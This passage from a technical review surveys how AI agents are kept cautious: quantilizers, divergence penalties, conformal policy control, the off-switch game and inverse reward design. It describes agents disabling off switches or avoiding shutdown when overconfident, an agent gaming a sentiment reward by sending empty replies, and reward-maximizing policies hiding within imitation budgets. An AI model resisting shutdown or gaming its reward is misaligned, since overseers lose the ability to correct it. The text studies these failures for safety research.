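| 0.1 | 118 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.01 | 127 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.001 | 134 | 10⁻³ |
| 0.0001 | 140 | 10⁻² |

Each further tenfold increase in the bound adds less yield. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, makes a similar criticism of quantilizers built from generative models, which learn to produce data like their training examples. Quantilizing such a model adds few bits of optimization for a large increase in the bound, since each halving of q adds one bit and doubles the bound. The resulting quantilizer is also safe only if the training distribution is safe.

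A common shortcut is to draw N actions from the base and take the best. The agent can't choose an action it didn't draw, so no action becomes more than N times as likely. Taking the best of 100 therefore has the same bound as q = 0.01. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this method to language models, using a learned reward model to score the responses. The scores may be accurate only for typical responses, so a search through many candidates tends to find atypical ones that the model overrates. The paper subtracts from each score a penalty that is larger for atypical responses. This can reduce harm if the dangerous responses are also atypical, but the bound is still a factor of N.

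Few experiments have tested quantilizers. According to the notes for one codebase listed in the software directory Ecosyste.ms, a quantilizing agent earned more true reward than imitation or ordinary reinforcement learning in every environment tested. One environment was a simulated hopping robot, where a poor policy reduces reward but does no irreversible harm.

### What repeated choices do to the bound

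If each batch can rupture the vessel only through the action taken in that batch, 25 choices with q = 0.01 have a total risk of at most 0.0025. This limit is still 100 times the operators' risk over 25 batches.

But some harms require a combination of actions. Suppose the vessel ruptures only if someone closes the relief valve on one shift and raises the temperature on the next. If operators take each action independently with probability 0.001, the base rate of ruptures is 10⁻⁶. A quantilizer that chooses separately on each shift can raise both probabilities to 0.1, which makes the probability of a rupture 0.01, or 10,000 times the base rate. Over n choices, the factor can reach (1/q)ⁿ.

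The agent can avoid this by ranking whole plans and sampling once from the top 1 percent. The factor is then 100 for every harm, including those that need a combination of actions. But this spreads the same amount of selection over all the batches, so with 25 batches and the yields above, the average yield falls from 127 to about 105, barely better than imitation.

### Penalties on divergence from a base policy

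Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often use a softer limit. They start from a base policy π₀, usually a model trained only to predict text, and look for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(a)] − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) × log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

Here r is the reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which the model earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent work omits the penalty, citing the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models.

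The best policy under the penalty has a simple form, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives:

π(a) = π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no action becomes more than e^(1/λ) times as likely as under the base. That factor is 148 for λ = 0.2, but about 485 million for λ = 0.05. Rewards that add up over a long task increase it further.

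Developers can instead limit the divergence, but this alone protects poorly against rare harms. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and it raises the probability of a harm from 10⁻⁶ under the base policy to at most 10⁻⁴. Another policy within the same limit could cause that harm with probability 0.38 and otherwise imitate the base policy. This is possible because the divergence is an average over actions, so a policy can stay within the limit while making one rare action far more likely.

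The reward being maximized is also an average. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) argues that maximizing this average leaves rare catastrophic outputs poorly controlled. Its method lets users set targets for chosen quantiles of the reward.

A divergence budget at least keeps an action at probability zero if the base never takes it. A limit on total variation distance, another common measure, can let the agent take such actions. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that under this limit, only the actions that maximize the agent's utility become more likely, even if the base is perfectly trustworthy.

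### When the base is a learned imitation

The agent usually has only a model of the operators' policy, trained on their recorded decisions, and the bounds apply to the model. Suppose operators never disconnect the alarm, but the model gives disconnecting it a probability of 0.0001. The error reduces the model's predictive accuracy by only 0.0001 nats, so training does little to remove it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 may then disconnect the alarm 1 percent of the time. Even an agent that copies the model exactly, and so has zero divergence from it, has infinite divergence from the operators' policy because it sometimes disconnects the alarm.

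Multiplying the base policy's rate for an action also multiplies any error in that rate, and these errors are hardest to find for the rarest actions. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a model takes an action at most once in a million choices requires about 3 million samples in which it never takes that action.

Cohen and colleagues show that these errors can be systematic. Their Bayesian imitator predicts by averaging over all computable models of the operators, weighted by posterior probability. Each extra bit of program length halves a model's prior. This idealized method is called Solomonoff induction.

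Take any model of the operators and some event E that has never happened. A modified copy makes the same predictions until E happens, and then predicts that the operators will do whatever earns the agent a near-maximal reward. The copy's program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, needed to describe E, the reward and the search for a good plan. Its prior is therefore about 2^(−Δ) times the original's. As with the copies that made the pessimistic planner cautious, the two posteriors keep that ratio until E happens. When E first happens, copies of this kind together hold at least about 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's credence. An agent that now switches to the reward-maximizing plan has a divergence from the imitator of at most

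KL(π ‖ imitator) ≤ Δ bits,

however long it continues. With Δ = 20, the switch costs at most 13.9 nats. Spread over a million actions, that is 0.000014 nats each.

The pessimistic planner's copies predicted zero reward after E. Here the copies make reward-seeking look like something an operator might do.

The agent can imitate the operators without using any of its budget until a suitable event occurs, and such events will keep occurring. For example, reaching the ten-millionth batch is unprecedented and takes few words to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that as time passes, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. More training data therefore hardly raises the safe budget.

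The theorem shows that a reward-maximizing policy fits within the budget. Whether that policy is dangerous depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that can permanently secure maximal reward only by taking control of how people assign it. The theorem doesn't show that a trained agent would find such a policy, and no real system performs Solomonoff induction.

### An agent that learned to say nothing

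To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base policy was Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained to predict text, which also played the student. A second model rated the sentiment of each of the student's replies from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. A fixed penalty for diverging from the base policy was hard to tune because the agent either ignored it after finding a rewarding strategy or never learned such a strategy. They therefore built a policy whose total divergence from the base policy couldn't exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

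With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then sent empty replies too, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of the divergence came at the start. After that, staying silent added little, because the base model also predicted that a silent conversation would stay silent. With 10 nats, the teacher used almost its whole budget trying to start the same pattern and partly succeeded.

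When the language model GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the base model's teacher to the 10-nat agent in 84.7 percent of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent in 88.7 percent. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation without changing the total budget, the 20-nat agent gave empty replies more often, and the 10-nat agent gave them about as often as before. The divergence per token had fallen, so a low divergence per token is poor evidence that an agent behaves like its base model.

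A budget of 10 nats can make a pattern of behaviour about 22,000 times as likely. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, and infer that the agent's behaviour differed more from human behaviour than from the model's. But nobody counted such conversations, and the training text may include broken transcripts with empty lines. The experiment also doesn't test the step of the theory in which near-optimal policies are simple because they are optimal, since silence was simple for other reasons.

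### Using the lowest plausible probability

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the average over models with a minimum. The imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* keeps a set of plausible models, chosen with α as in the guardrail, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it.

| Action | Model 1 (posterior 0.90) | Model 2 (0.09) | Model 3 (0.01) | Average | Minimum |
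|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary batch | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.933 | 0.60 |
| Hot batch | 0.05 | 0.199 | 0.38 | 0.067 | 0.05 |
| Disconnect the alarm | 0 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0 |

Taking the minimum rules out disconnecting the alarm, because one plausible model assigns zero probability to the operator doing it. The minima add up to 0.65, so the imitator has a 0.35 probability of asking for help instead.

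If the plausible set contains the operator's true policy, each minimum is at most the true probability. The agent's divergence from the minima is then at least as large as its divergence from the operator's policy, so limiting the divergence from the minima also limits the divergence from the operator's policy. As with the guardrail, the true policy probably stays in the set if α is much smaller than that policy's prior probability.

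The agent must be free not to act. In the example, any policy that always picks an action has a divergence of at least 0.43 nats, and if every action had a minimum of zero, none would fit within any budget. The chance of asking for help tends to zero because the sum of its cubes over all time is finite. Ignoring constants, this still allows about 10,000 requests for help in a million steps. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* proves that the imitator's total divergence from the demonstrator over t steps grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the average per step shrinks.

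Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator at a practical scale, so Cohen and colleagues have no experiment supporting it. They suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate the plausible set, but they hesitate to recommend using an ensemble where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

### Setting the limit from the safe policy's own record

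Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, measure the harm done by a safe policy that the agent can run itself. If that policy is an imitation, its errors show up in the record, provided they are common enough. The agent then limits a new policy π by choosing actions with probabilities proportional to

min(π(a), k × π₀(a)).

Raising k lets the agent move away from the safe policy π₀ and toward π. To choose k, the method estimates the limited policy's loss by reweighting data recorded under the safe policy. If the limited policy would take some action five times as often as the safe policy, each record of that action counts five times. The method also adds a worst-case loss for the next, unseen action. It raises k in steps and stops before the estimated loss exceeds the tolerance people have set. Picking the least restricted policy that looks safe would instead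 favour policies that happen to look safer in the data than they are.

The expected loss stays within the tolerance plus a term that is small if no single record affects k much. The theorem assumes exact weights, but the working version approximates them. The theorem also limits the average loss across situations, not the loss in each one, and it requires the mix of situations to stay the same.

In one test, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without a limit, over 80 percent of its proposals were soon infeasible. The method kept the share of infeasible proposals near the chosen tolerance. With tolerances above 0.6, the model did slightly better than without a limit, probably because it wasted fewer evaluations.

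An infeasible proposal is a common failure that does little harm. But for a rare catastrophe, the worst-case loss added for the unseen action makes up most of the estimate. If a rupture counts as a loss of 1 and the largest weight is 100, a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ requires about a million recorded actions, even if none of them ruptured a vessel.

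## Deferring to a person because the objective is uncertain

The methods so far rely on people to define harm, demonstrate safe behaviour or set a tolerance. An agent may also be unsure what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) show in *The Off-Switch Game* that this uncertainty can give an agent a reason to let a person overrule it. They were responding to the worry that an agent with almost any fixed goal would resist being switched off, because it couldn't achieve the goal afterwards. Their agent tries to serve a person's goal without knowing exactly what it is, so it treats the person's decision to switch it off as evidence that its plan was bad.

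### The choice between acting, asking and switching off

The agent is considering a single action. Let U be the value of that action to the person, where doing nothing is worth 0. The person knows U but can't write it down for the agent, which has only a probability distribution over it. The agent has three options:

- It can act at once, which is worth E[U] on average. This includes disabling the off switch, since either way the person has no say.
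- It can ask, by announcing the action and waiting. The person then allows the action or switches the agent off. Unlike a mentor, the person doesn't choose the action.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

If π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, the incentive to ask is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

A rational person allows the action only when U is positive. Asking is then worth G = E[max(U, 0)], the average gain when harmful cases count as zero. Let B = E[max(−U, 0)] be the average loss when beneficial cases count as zero. Since E[U] = G − B,

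Δ = G − max(G − B, 0) = min(G, B).

Neither G nor B can be negative, so asking is never worse than acting or switching itself off. If the agent would otherwise act, asking avoids B, the losses that the person would block. If it would otherwise switch itself off, asking gains G. The incentive to ask, Δ, is strictly positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. Δ is the value of information, which is the value of deciding after learning whether U is positive, minus the value of the best decision without knowing.

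The result depends on the person's answer being related to U. If lightning switched the agent off with a fixed probability, regardless of U, waiting would be worth only a fraction of E[U], which is never more than the value of the better option between acting and switching off.

The same formula applies when the person knows more about the facts. Suppose a hot batch gains 1 if the reactor vessel holds and loses 100 if it ruptures, and an engineer knows the vessel's condition. With the rupture probabilities used so far, the batch is worth 0.90 on average if the vessel is sound, −1.02 if the seals are worn and −59.6 if the wall is cracked. Weighting these values by the controller's posteriors gives G = 0.81 and B = 0.69. Running the batch without asking is worth 0.12, so a controller who can't ask should go ahead, but asking the engineer raises the value to 0.81.

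### How overconfidence removes the reason to ask

If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with a positive mean μ and standard deviation σ, the value of asking a rational person is

B = σ × φ(μ/σ) − μ × Φ(−μ/σ),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. The table shows how this changes with σ when the mean is 1.

| Standard deviation | Credence that the action is harmful | Value of asking | Choice if asking costs 0.01 |
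|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.083 | Ask |
| 0.58 | 0.042 | 0.010 | About equal |
| 0.25 | 0.00003 | 0.0000018 | Act |

Suppose the correct standard deviation is 1 but the agent believes it is 0.25. The agent acts without asking and does harm in 15.9 percent of decisions, about 5,000 times as often as it expects. It loses an average of 0.073 per decision compared with an agent that asks, after subtracting the penalty for asking. The opposite mistake leads to a smaller loss in this example. If the correct figure is 0.25 and the agent believes it is 1, it asks needlessly and loses about 0.01.

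Designers can make an agent too uncertain about its objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated an agent that receives a noisy estimate of what a customer wants. The agent was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Exaggerating the uncertainty reduced its value, and the reduction was larger when the agent had more actions to choose from. An agent that discounts its evidence too heavily has trouble picking a good action to propose.

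### A bound from the cost of asking

The following bound is not one of the theorems in *The Off-Switch Game*, but it follows from the formula for the incentive. Suppose asking a rational person costs c, and the agent expects the action to do more good than harm. Asking is worth G − c and acting is worth G − B, so the agent acts without asking only if

B ≤ c.

The agent's expected loss from harmful outcomes is therefore at most the cost of asking. Markov's inequality turns this into a limit on the probability of a large loss. Outcomes that lose K or more contribute at least K × P(U ≤ −K) to B, so

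P(U ≤ −K) ≤ B/K ≤ c/K.

If asking the person causes a loss of 0.01, the agent acts without asking only when it assigns a probability of at most 0.0001 to a loss of 100 or more. Over n such actions, the probability it assigns to at least one such loss is at most 0.0001n, or 0.1 for a thousand actions. Halving the loss from asking halves both limits.

Like a harm cap, the bound restricts actions according to their estimated risk, but it is stricter for larger losses and people don't have to choose the limit directly. They still need to get the utilities right, as with any rule based on expected losses.

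The bound also holds only for the agent's own credences. With c = 0.01, it limits the probability of a loss of 1 or more to 0.01. The overconfident agent in the table assigns such a loss a probability below 10⁻¹⁵, but the real probability is 0.023 if the correct standard deviation is 1. In the reactor example, a controller who gives worn seals a credence of 0.001 and a cracked wall 0.0001 has an expected loss of 0.007. He therefore runs the hot batch without asking, although the chance of a rupture is 0.60 if the wall is cracked.

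### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of when to stop it, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. They model milder errors by assuming that people seldom make a mistake when much is at stake. An action that would cause a loss of k wins approval with probability

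1 / (1 + exp(k/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable person. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, use normally distributed errors instead. If the person misjudges the action and the status quo independently, each with a standard deviation of s, the probability of approval is

Φ(−k / (√2 × s)).

| Loss if the action goes ahead | Chance of approval, β = 1 | Chance of approval, s = 1 |
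|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 8 × 10⁻¹³ |

Under both formulas, a person would almost never approve a catastrophic action. That assumption may be reasonable when mistakes come from slips of attention, but not when the person lacks a crucial fact, such as a mentor who doesn't know that a wall is cracked.

For a normally distributed belief, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that

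Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction).

π′(U) is the rate at which approval becomes more likely as the action gets better, and a correction is a decision that overrides what the agent would have done. The negative term is the value that would be lost if corrections came at random, and the positive term reflects how closely the person's answers follow the value of the action. For an agent whose belief about U has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, with the normal errors from the table, the incentive at s = 0.5 is 0.233 − 0.207 = 0.026, so the agent still asks. At s = 1, it is 0.195 − 0.282 = −0.087, and the agent acts without asking.

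Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption of normal distributions. They let the person be right with probability r₊ when the action is good and r₋ when it is bad. As the proof of their main theorem shows, asking is then better than acting if

r₋ × B > (1 − r₊) × G.

The left side is the loss the person prevents, and the right side is the gain the person wrongly blocks. If r₊ and r₋ are equal, the agent in the first row of the overconfidence table should ask anyone who is wrong less than about 7 percent of the time. The overconfident agent in the last row would ask only someone who is wrong less than about two times in a million.

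The agent also stops deferring when the person's answer gives it no information. If the person approves everything, asking leads to the same action as not asking, so the agent skips the question if asking has any downside. If the person refuses everything, asking is worth no more than switching off, so the agent acts without asking whenever it expects a net gain.

Errors also weaken the cost-of-asking bound. The agent now acts without asking if

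B ≤ (c + (1 − r₊) × G) / r₋.

If asking the person incurs a loss of c = 0.01, the gain at stake is G = 1.08, and the person is right 99 percent of the time, the expected loss can reach 0.021, about twice the loss from asking alone. Because G is multiplied by the person's error rate, an agent that expects large gains is less willing to risk a mistaken refusal.

The products in these formulas are exact only if the person's accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gain or loss. Suppose that, of every 100 harmful actions, 99 would each cause a loss of 1 and one would cause a loss of 1,000. A person who stops the 99 and misses the large one is right about 99 percent of these actions but prevents only 9 percent of the total loss. The agent needs to know both how often the person is right and which harms the person can recognize.

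### Learning what the person prefers before deciding

The original game takes the agent's belief about U as given. Benavoli and colleagues add a step in which the agent learns it. The person first sends a set of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The agent uses these to estimate a utility function and how uncertain that estimate is. It then proposes a new option and decides whether to ask the person.

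If asking is free, the cases are:

| | Person never errs | Person sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is certain of the utilities | Asking is as good as the best alternative | Asking is never best |
| Agent is uncertain | Asking is always best | Asking is best if the answer is informative enough |

If asking carries a penalty, an agent that is certain of the objective never asks, even if the person never makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to keep control shouldn't penalize an agent for communicating with them.

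They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the agent learned from 30 noisy comparisons. An agent that kept only its single best estimate of the utilities, as they say an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Three methods that represented the uncertainty sometimes deferred, and their decisions differed little even though two were only approximate. The result for the single-estimate agent follows from the theorem, because that agent has no uncertainty and the simulated person makes errors. The similarity between the other methods is more informative, because it suggests that an approximate posterior may be enough to preserve most of the deference. However, all of these agents had a suitable prior, because the experimenters drew the true utilities from the same family of functions that the agents used for learning.

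Benavoli and colleagues interpret any decision not to defer as disabling the off switch, but in a real system these can be different actions. A program that sends a routine email without asking may still stop when told to, so the results are better evidence about when an agent will ask for approval than about whether it will resist being stopped.

### When the agent has the wrong set of objectives

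Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a programming error can remove the agent's incentive to ask. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an agent tries to maximize a reward that only the person knows. In Carey's example, the agent chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. There is a 0.1 probability that the agent's reward function contains a sign error, which makes the agent calculate the risky option's value as 2 or 54.

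Both figures are better than 1, so the faulty agent takes the risky option whatever it learns about the person. The sign error coincides with the bad case 5 percent of the time, and these cases contribute −2.5 to the average result. The other 95 percent can contribute at most 1.45, so nothing the person does can make the average positive. An off switch doesn't help if the agent decides for itself whether to obey, because it thinks shutting down would give up at least 2. In the terms used above, the agent believes that B is zero.

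Carey then considers an agent whose code forces it to shut down on command. The person can order the safe option and shut the agent down if it disobeys. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the faulty version of the agent will avoid the situation in which the switch works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes even the correctly programmed agent shut down and produce nothing. A reward that exactly compensates the agent for shutting down is fragile, because any slight benefit from avoiding the switch would change the agent's choice.

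A trial period of obedience can fail too. Milli and colleagues proposed that an agent obey every order for a while and continue deferring if its model predicts those orders badly. Carey imagines a model that treats two different actions as the same one. It predicts every order perfectly, so the agent stops deferring and keeps taking the worse of the two actions.

Defenders of the off-switch game can reply that its theorem doesn't guarantee deference from an agent with a false belief, and that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves warn that overconfident agents will be hard to correct. This reply defends the theorem but doesn't answer Carey's practical objection. People want an off switch mainly for when something else has failed, but this one depends on the prior and the reward function being right. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that people can verify separately and that the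 agent has no incentive to remove. He considers such a design feasible but doesn't provide one.

### Correcting a confident agent in time

Even an agent that considers the right objective possible may respond too slowly to a correction. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure. Only the person knows whether they are building shape A or shape B. At one point, the next block must go at the side for shape A, but can go at the side or on top for shape B.

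The person wants A and puts a block at the side. The robot interprets this literally, as the move of someone who is building alone and picks at random among the best moves. It gives the move a probability of 1 if the goal is A and 1/2 if the goal is B. If its credence in A was b, Bayes' rule raises it to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

For b = 0.3, the robot's new credence in the right shape is 0.46. It still thinks B is more likely, so it adds the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. The person couldn't have prevented this by putting a block on top, because that move fits only B. If the robot starts with a credence above 2/3 in the wrong shape, the person has no move that prevents the mistake. Making the person more rational doesn't help, because a perfectly rational builder who wanted B might also have put the block at the side.

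Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot interpret each move as a deliberate signal. A person who wanted B and knew how the robot reasoned would put the block on top, since this would leave no doubt. The robot can therefore infer from a block at the side that the person wants A. They prove that in games where both players can match goals to actions in this way, the robot can identify the goal after a single move, and one round of this reasoning gives an optimal joint strategy.

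The method has the opposite weakness if the person isn't trying to signal. Someone who wants B and puts a block at the side without thinking about the robot will get A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that the robot is still more responsive to what people do, so people have more control over the result. This is an advantage for someone who understands how the robot interprets their moves, but the robot could misunderstand a newcomer's first move, and the newcomer may not get another if the action is irreversible.

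### What happens after the agent has learned all it can

The incentive to ask also shrinks as the agent learns. Once the agent has learned everything it can about what people want, it learns nothing new from their answers and has no further reason to defer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others call this the problem of "fully updated deference". Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as a response from MIRI, Yudkowsky's organization, to the approach of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley.

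The agent may disable its off switch while it is still uncertain about the objective. Suppose its belief about U has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and it can learn U by observing people. It can disable the switch, find out whether the action is good, and act only if it is. This has an expected value of 1.083, the same as asking a rational person. If people sometimes make mistakes, or if asking lowers the payoff more than observing does, the agent prefers to disable the switch and observe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game has this limitation, because the person's decision is its only source of information about the objective.

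Designers can't easily keep an agent deferring to people by making its uncertainty about the objective permanent. Asking people is only useful if their behaviour reveals something about the objective, and in that case the agent can learn enough to stop asking.

One reply is that the loss of deference is harmless if the agent has learned the right objective, because an agent that knows exactly what people want would do what they would have approved. To learn the right objective, the agent must start with a prior that gives it positive probability, and the evidence must distinguish it from its rivals. On this view, the underlying problem is a bad prior, which becomes apparent as the agent learns.

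But people most need to intervene when a system is confident about the wrong objective. *Astral Codex Ten* illustrates the dispute with an AI system that is determined to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The system might ask which colour that is, but it has no doubt about the paperclips. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a forum discussion, links the problem to Carey's objection. An agent that is convinced someone loves vanilla ice cream may dismiss their request for chocolate as a failure to admit a plain taste, whereas a less certain agent might listen.

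The argument is strongest for an agent that can learn quickly and has the wrong objectives in its prior. It is weaker while the agent still has much to learn, because asking may be the easiest way to find out. The off-switch game doesn't show how long that period lasts or how people could tell that it has ended.

### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows the value of the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side know something the other doesn't. In the paper's main example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the code it has obtained is "legacy" or "modern". All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

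| Operating system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. Her best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. This gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 over all four cases. The best joint policy is for the agent to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The agent sometimes acts without asking, even though the person is rational and shares its goal, because asking only about modern code lets her infer which kind of code it has.

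Garber and colleagues prove that if the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows, there is an optimal policy in which the agent always asks the person to decide. If instead the agent knows everything relevant that the person knows, it never needs to ask. Both results hold even if neither knows the full situation.

Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the agent ask less often. Garber and colleagues show this with a second version of the file example that has three equally likely operating systems and two types of code.

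| Operating system | Value of running type A | Value of running type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version, the best policy is for the agent to ask every time and for her to approve only on version 2.0. This policy averages 1 and never causes a loss. If she sees the full version, the best policy is for the agent to run type A without asking and ask only about type B, which she refuses on version 1.0. The average rises to 4/3, but the chance of losing 2 is now 1 in 6. So a policy can be better on average and still do more harm, and a separate cap on harm might rule it out.

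One remedy is for the agent to report what it knows when it asks. In the first file example, one word about the type of code would be enough for the person to approve legacy code on version 1.0 and modern code on version 2.0, for an average of 2 and no losses. Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is optimal if the agent can communicate everything it has observed. If it can send only a limited set of messages, however, adding one more possible message can change its best policy from always asking to almost never asking.

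Their model also assumes that the agent loses nothing by asking, that there is a single decision, and that the person is rational and shares the agent's goal. They note that Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the first of these assumptions is necessary for the main results of the original game. Reporting everything is hardest when the agent has far more data than a person can read. A plant engineer can use a one-word warning about a crack, but the agent can give that warning only if it has recognized that its sensor readings indicate a crack.

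## Planning cautiously over several possible objectives

When a robot encounters something its designers never considered, there may be no time to ask them what they want. It then has to choose a plan using only the probabilities it assigns to the possible objectives.

### Why uncertainty alone brings no caution

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route across unfamiliar ground or a longer one along a dirt path. It considers two reward functions, rules that assign a reward to each outcome.

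| Reward function | Credence | Short route | Dirt path |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, crossing the ground is fine | 0.90 | 10 | 6 |
| R2, crossing the ground is a disaster | 0.10 | −20 | 6 |
| Average | | 7 | 6 |

A robot that maximizes average reward takes the short route. It would do the same if it were certain that the short route was worth 7, so its uncertainty does not affect its choice.

This holds for any policy. If u(s, a) is the expected frequency with which a policy takes action a in situation s, its total reward is Σ u(s, a) × R(s, a). Averaging over the possible reward functions gives

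E[Σ u(s, a) × R(s, a)] = Σ u(s, a) × E[R(s, a)].

The right side is the policy's total reward under the mean reward function. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which adapts a 2007 result by Ramachandran and Amir, concludes that the best policy on average is the best policy for the mean reward. This step requires that u not depend on R, so it fails if the robot can learn about R while acting and change its behaviour.

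For example, a robot can scrap a spare part now for a reward of 1, or keep it for one of two machines. People want only one of the machines, and each is equally likely to be the right one. Installing the part is worth 20 in the right machine and −20 in the wrong one. If the robot never learns which is right, installing the part is worth 0 on average, so it should scrap it. If the robot will learn with probability c, keeping the part is worth 20c on average, so it should keep it if c is above 0.05.

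Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, prove a general result for an agent that receives the true reward function at some random later time. The value of its policy has two parts: the mean reward it collects before then and its average ability to pursue the possible rewards afterwards. If the agent never receives the true reward function, it can't do better than maximize the mean reward. The off-switch game also depends on the agent learning about the objective, which it does from the person's answer.

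An agent that can't get new information will be cautious only if it is averse to risk. In an example from *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated agent can cross a tile whose reward it doesn't know or go around it. Under the mean reward, crossing is worth 8.0 and going around is worth 5.2. If the agent subtracts two standard deviations to allow for its uncertainty, crossing is worth 2.7, so the agent goes around.

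### Treating a stated reward as evidence

A cautious planner needs to be uncertain about the right things. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues derive this uncertainty from the reward function the designer wrote, which they call the proxy. They treat the proxy as evidence about the true reward, and assume only that the proxy probably leads to good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind.

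They describe each route by a list of features, φ, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. A reward function is a list of weights, w, and the reward for a route is the weighted sum w·φ. Let φ̃ be the average features of the robot's routes when it follows the proxy in the designer's training environment. The posterior is then

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(ρ × w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where ρ measures how reliably the designer picks good proxies, and Z(w) sums the exponential over all the proxies she could have picked.

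Suppose that in training the robot can cross grass or follow a dirt path, and the proxy makes it follow the path. With ρ = 1, a designer for whom the path is better by 2 picks such a proxy with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, while a designer for whom the grass is better by 2 picks one with probability 0.12. If the robot starts out considering both designers equally likely, its credence that the path is better rises to 0.88.

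If the training environment contains no lava, the lava component of φ̃ is zero for every proxy, so the weight on lava drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). The robot learns about grass and dirt, but if the lava weight is independent of the others under the prior, its posterior equals its prior, even if the proxy sets that weight to zero.

Z(w) takes a lot of computation, because each possible proxy requires solving a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it from a sample of proxies, or replace it with a formula that treats the proxy's behaviour as if it were ρ demonstrations by an expert. The robot then draws a set of weights from the posterior and picks the route whose worst case across those weights is best.

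### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated grids. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test map was 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. They compared how often a robot entered lava when it took the proxy literally and when it used inverse reward design.

In the two easier versions, the robot's sensors had an indicator for each type of terrain. In one, the proxy left out lava. In the other, two sensors had always agreed during training, but one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. Relying on either sensor would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognized.

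The two harder versions had no indicator for lava. Each cell gave 50 noisy measurements, and the designer wanted to assign +1 to the target, +0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass. In one version, she fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of these three terrains. In the other, a classifier labelled every cell as one of the three before the robot calculated its reward.

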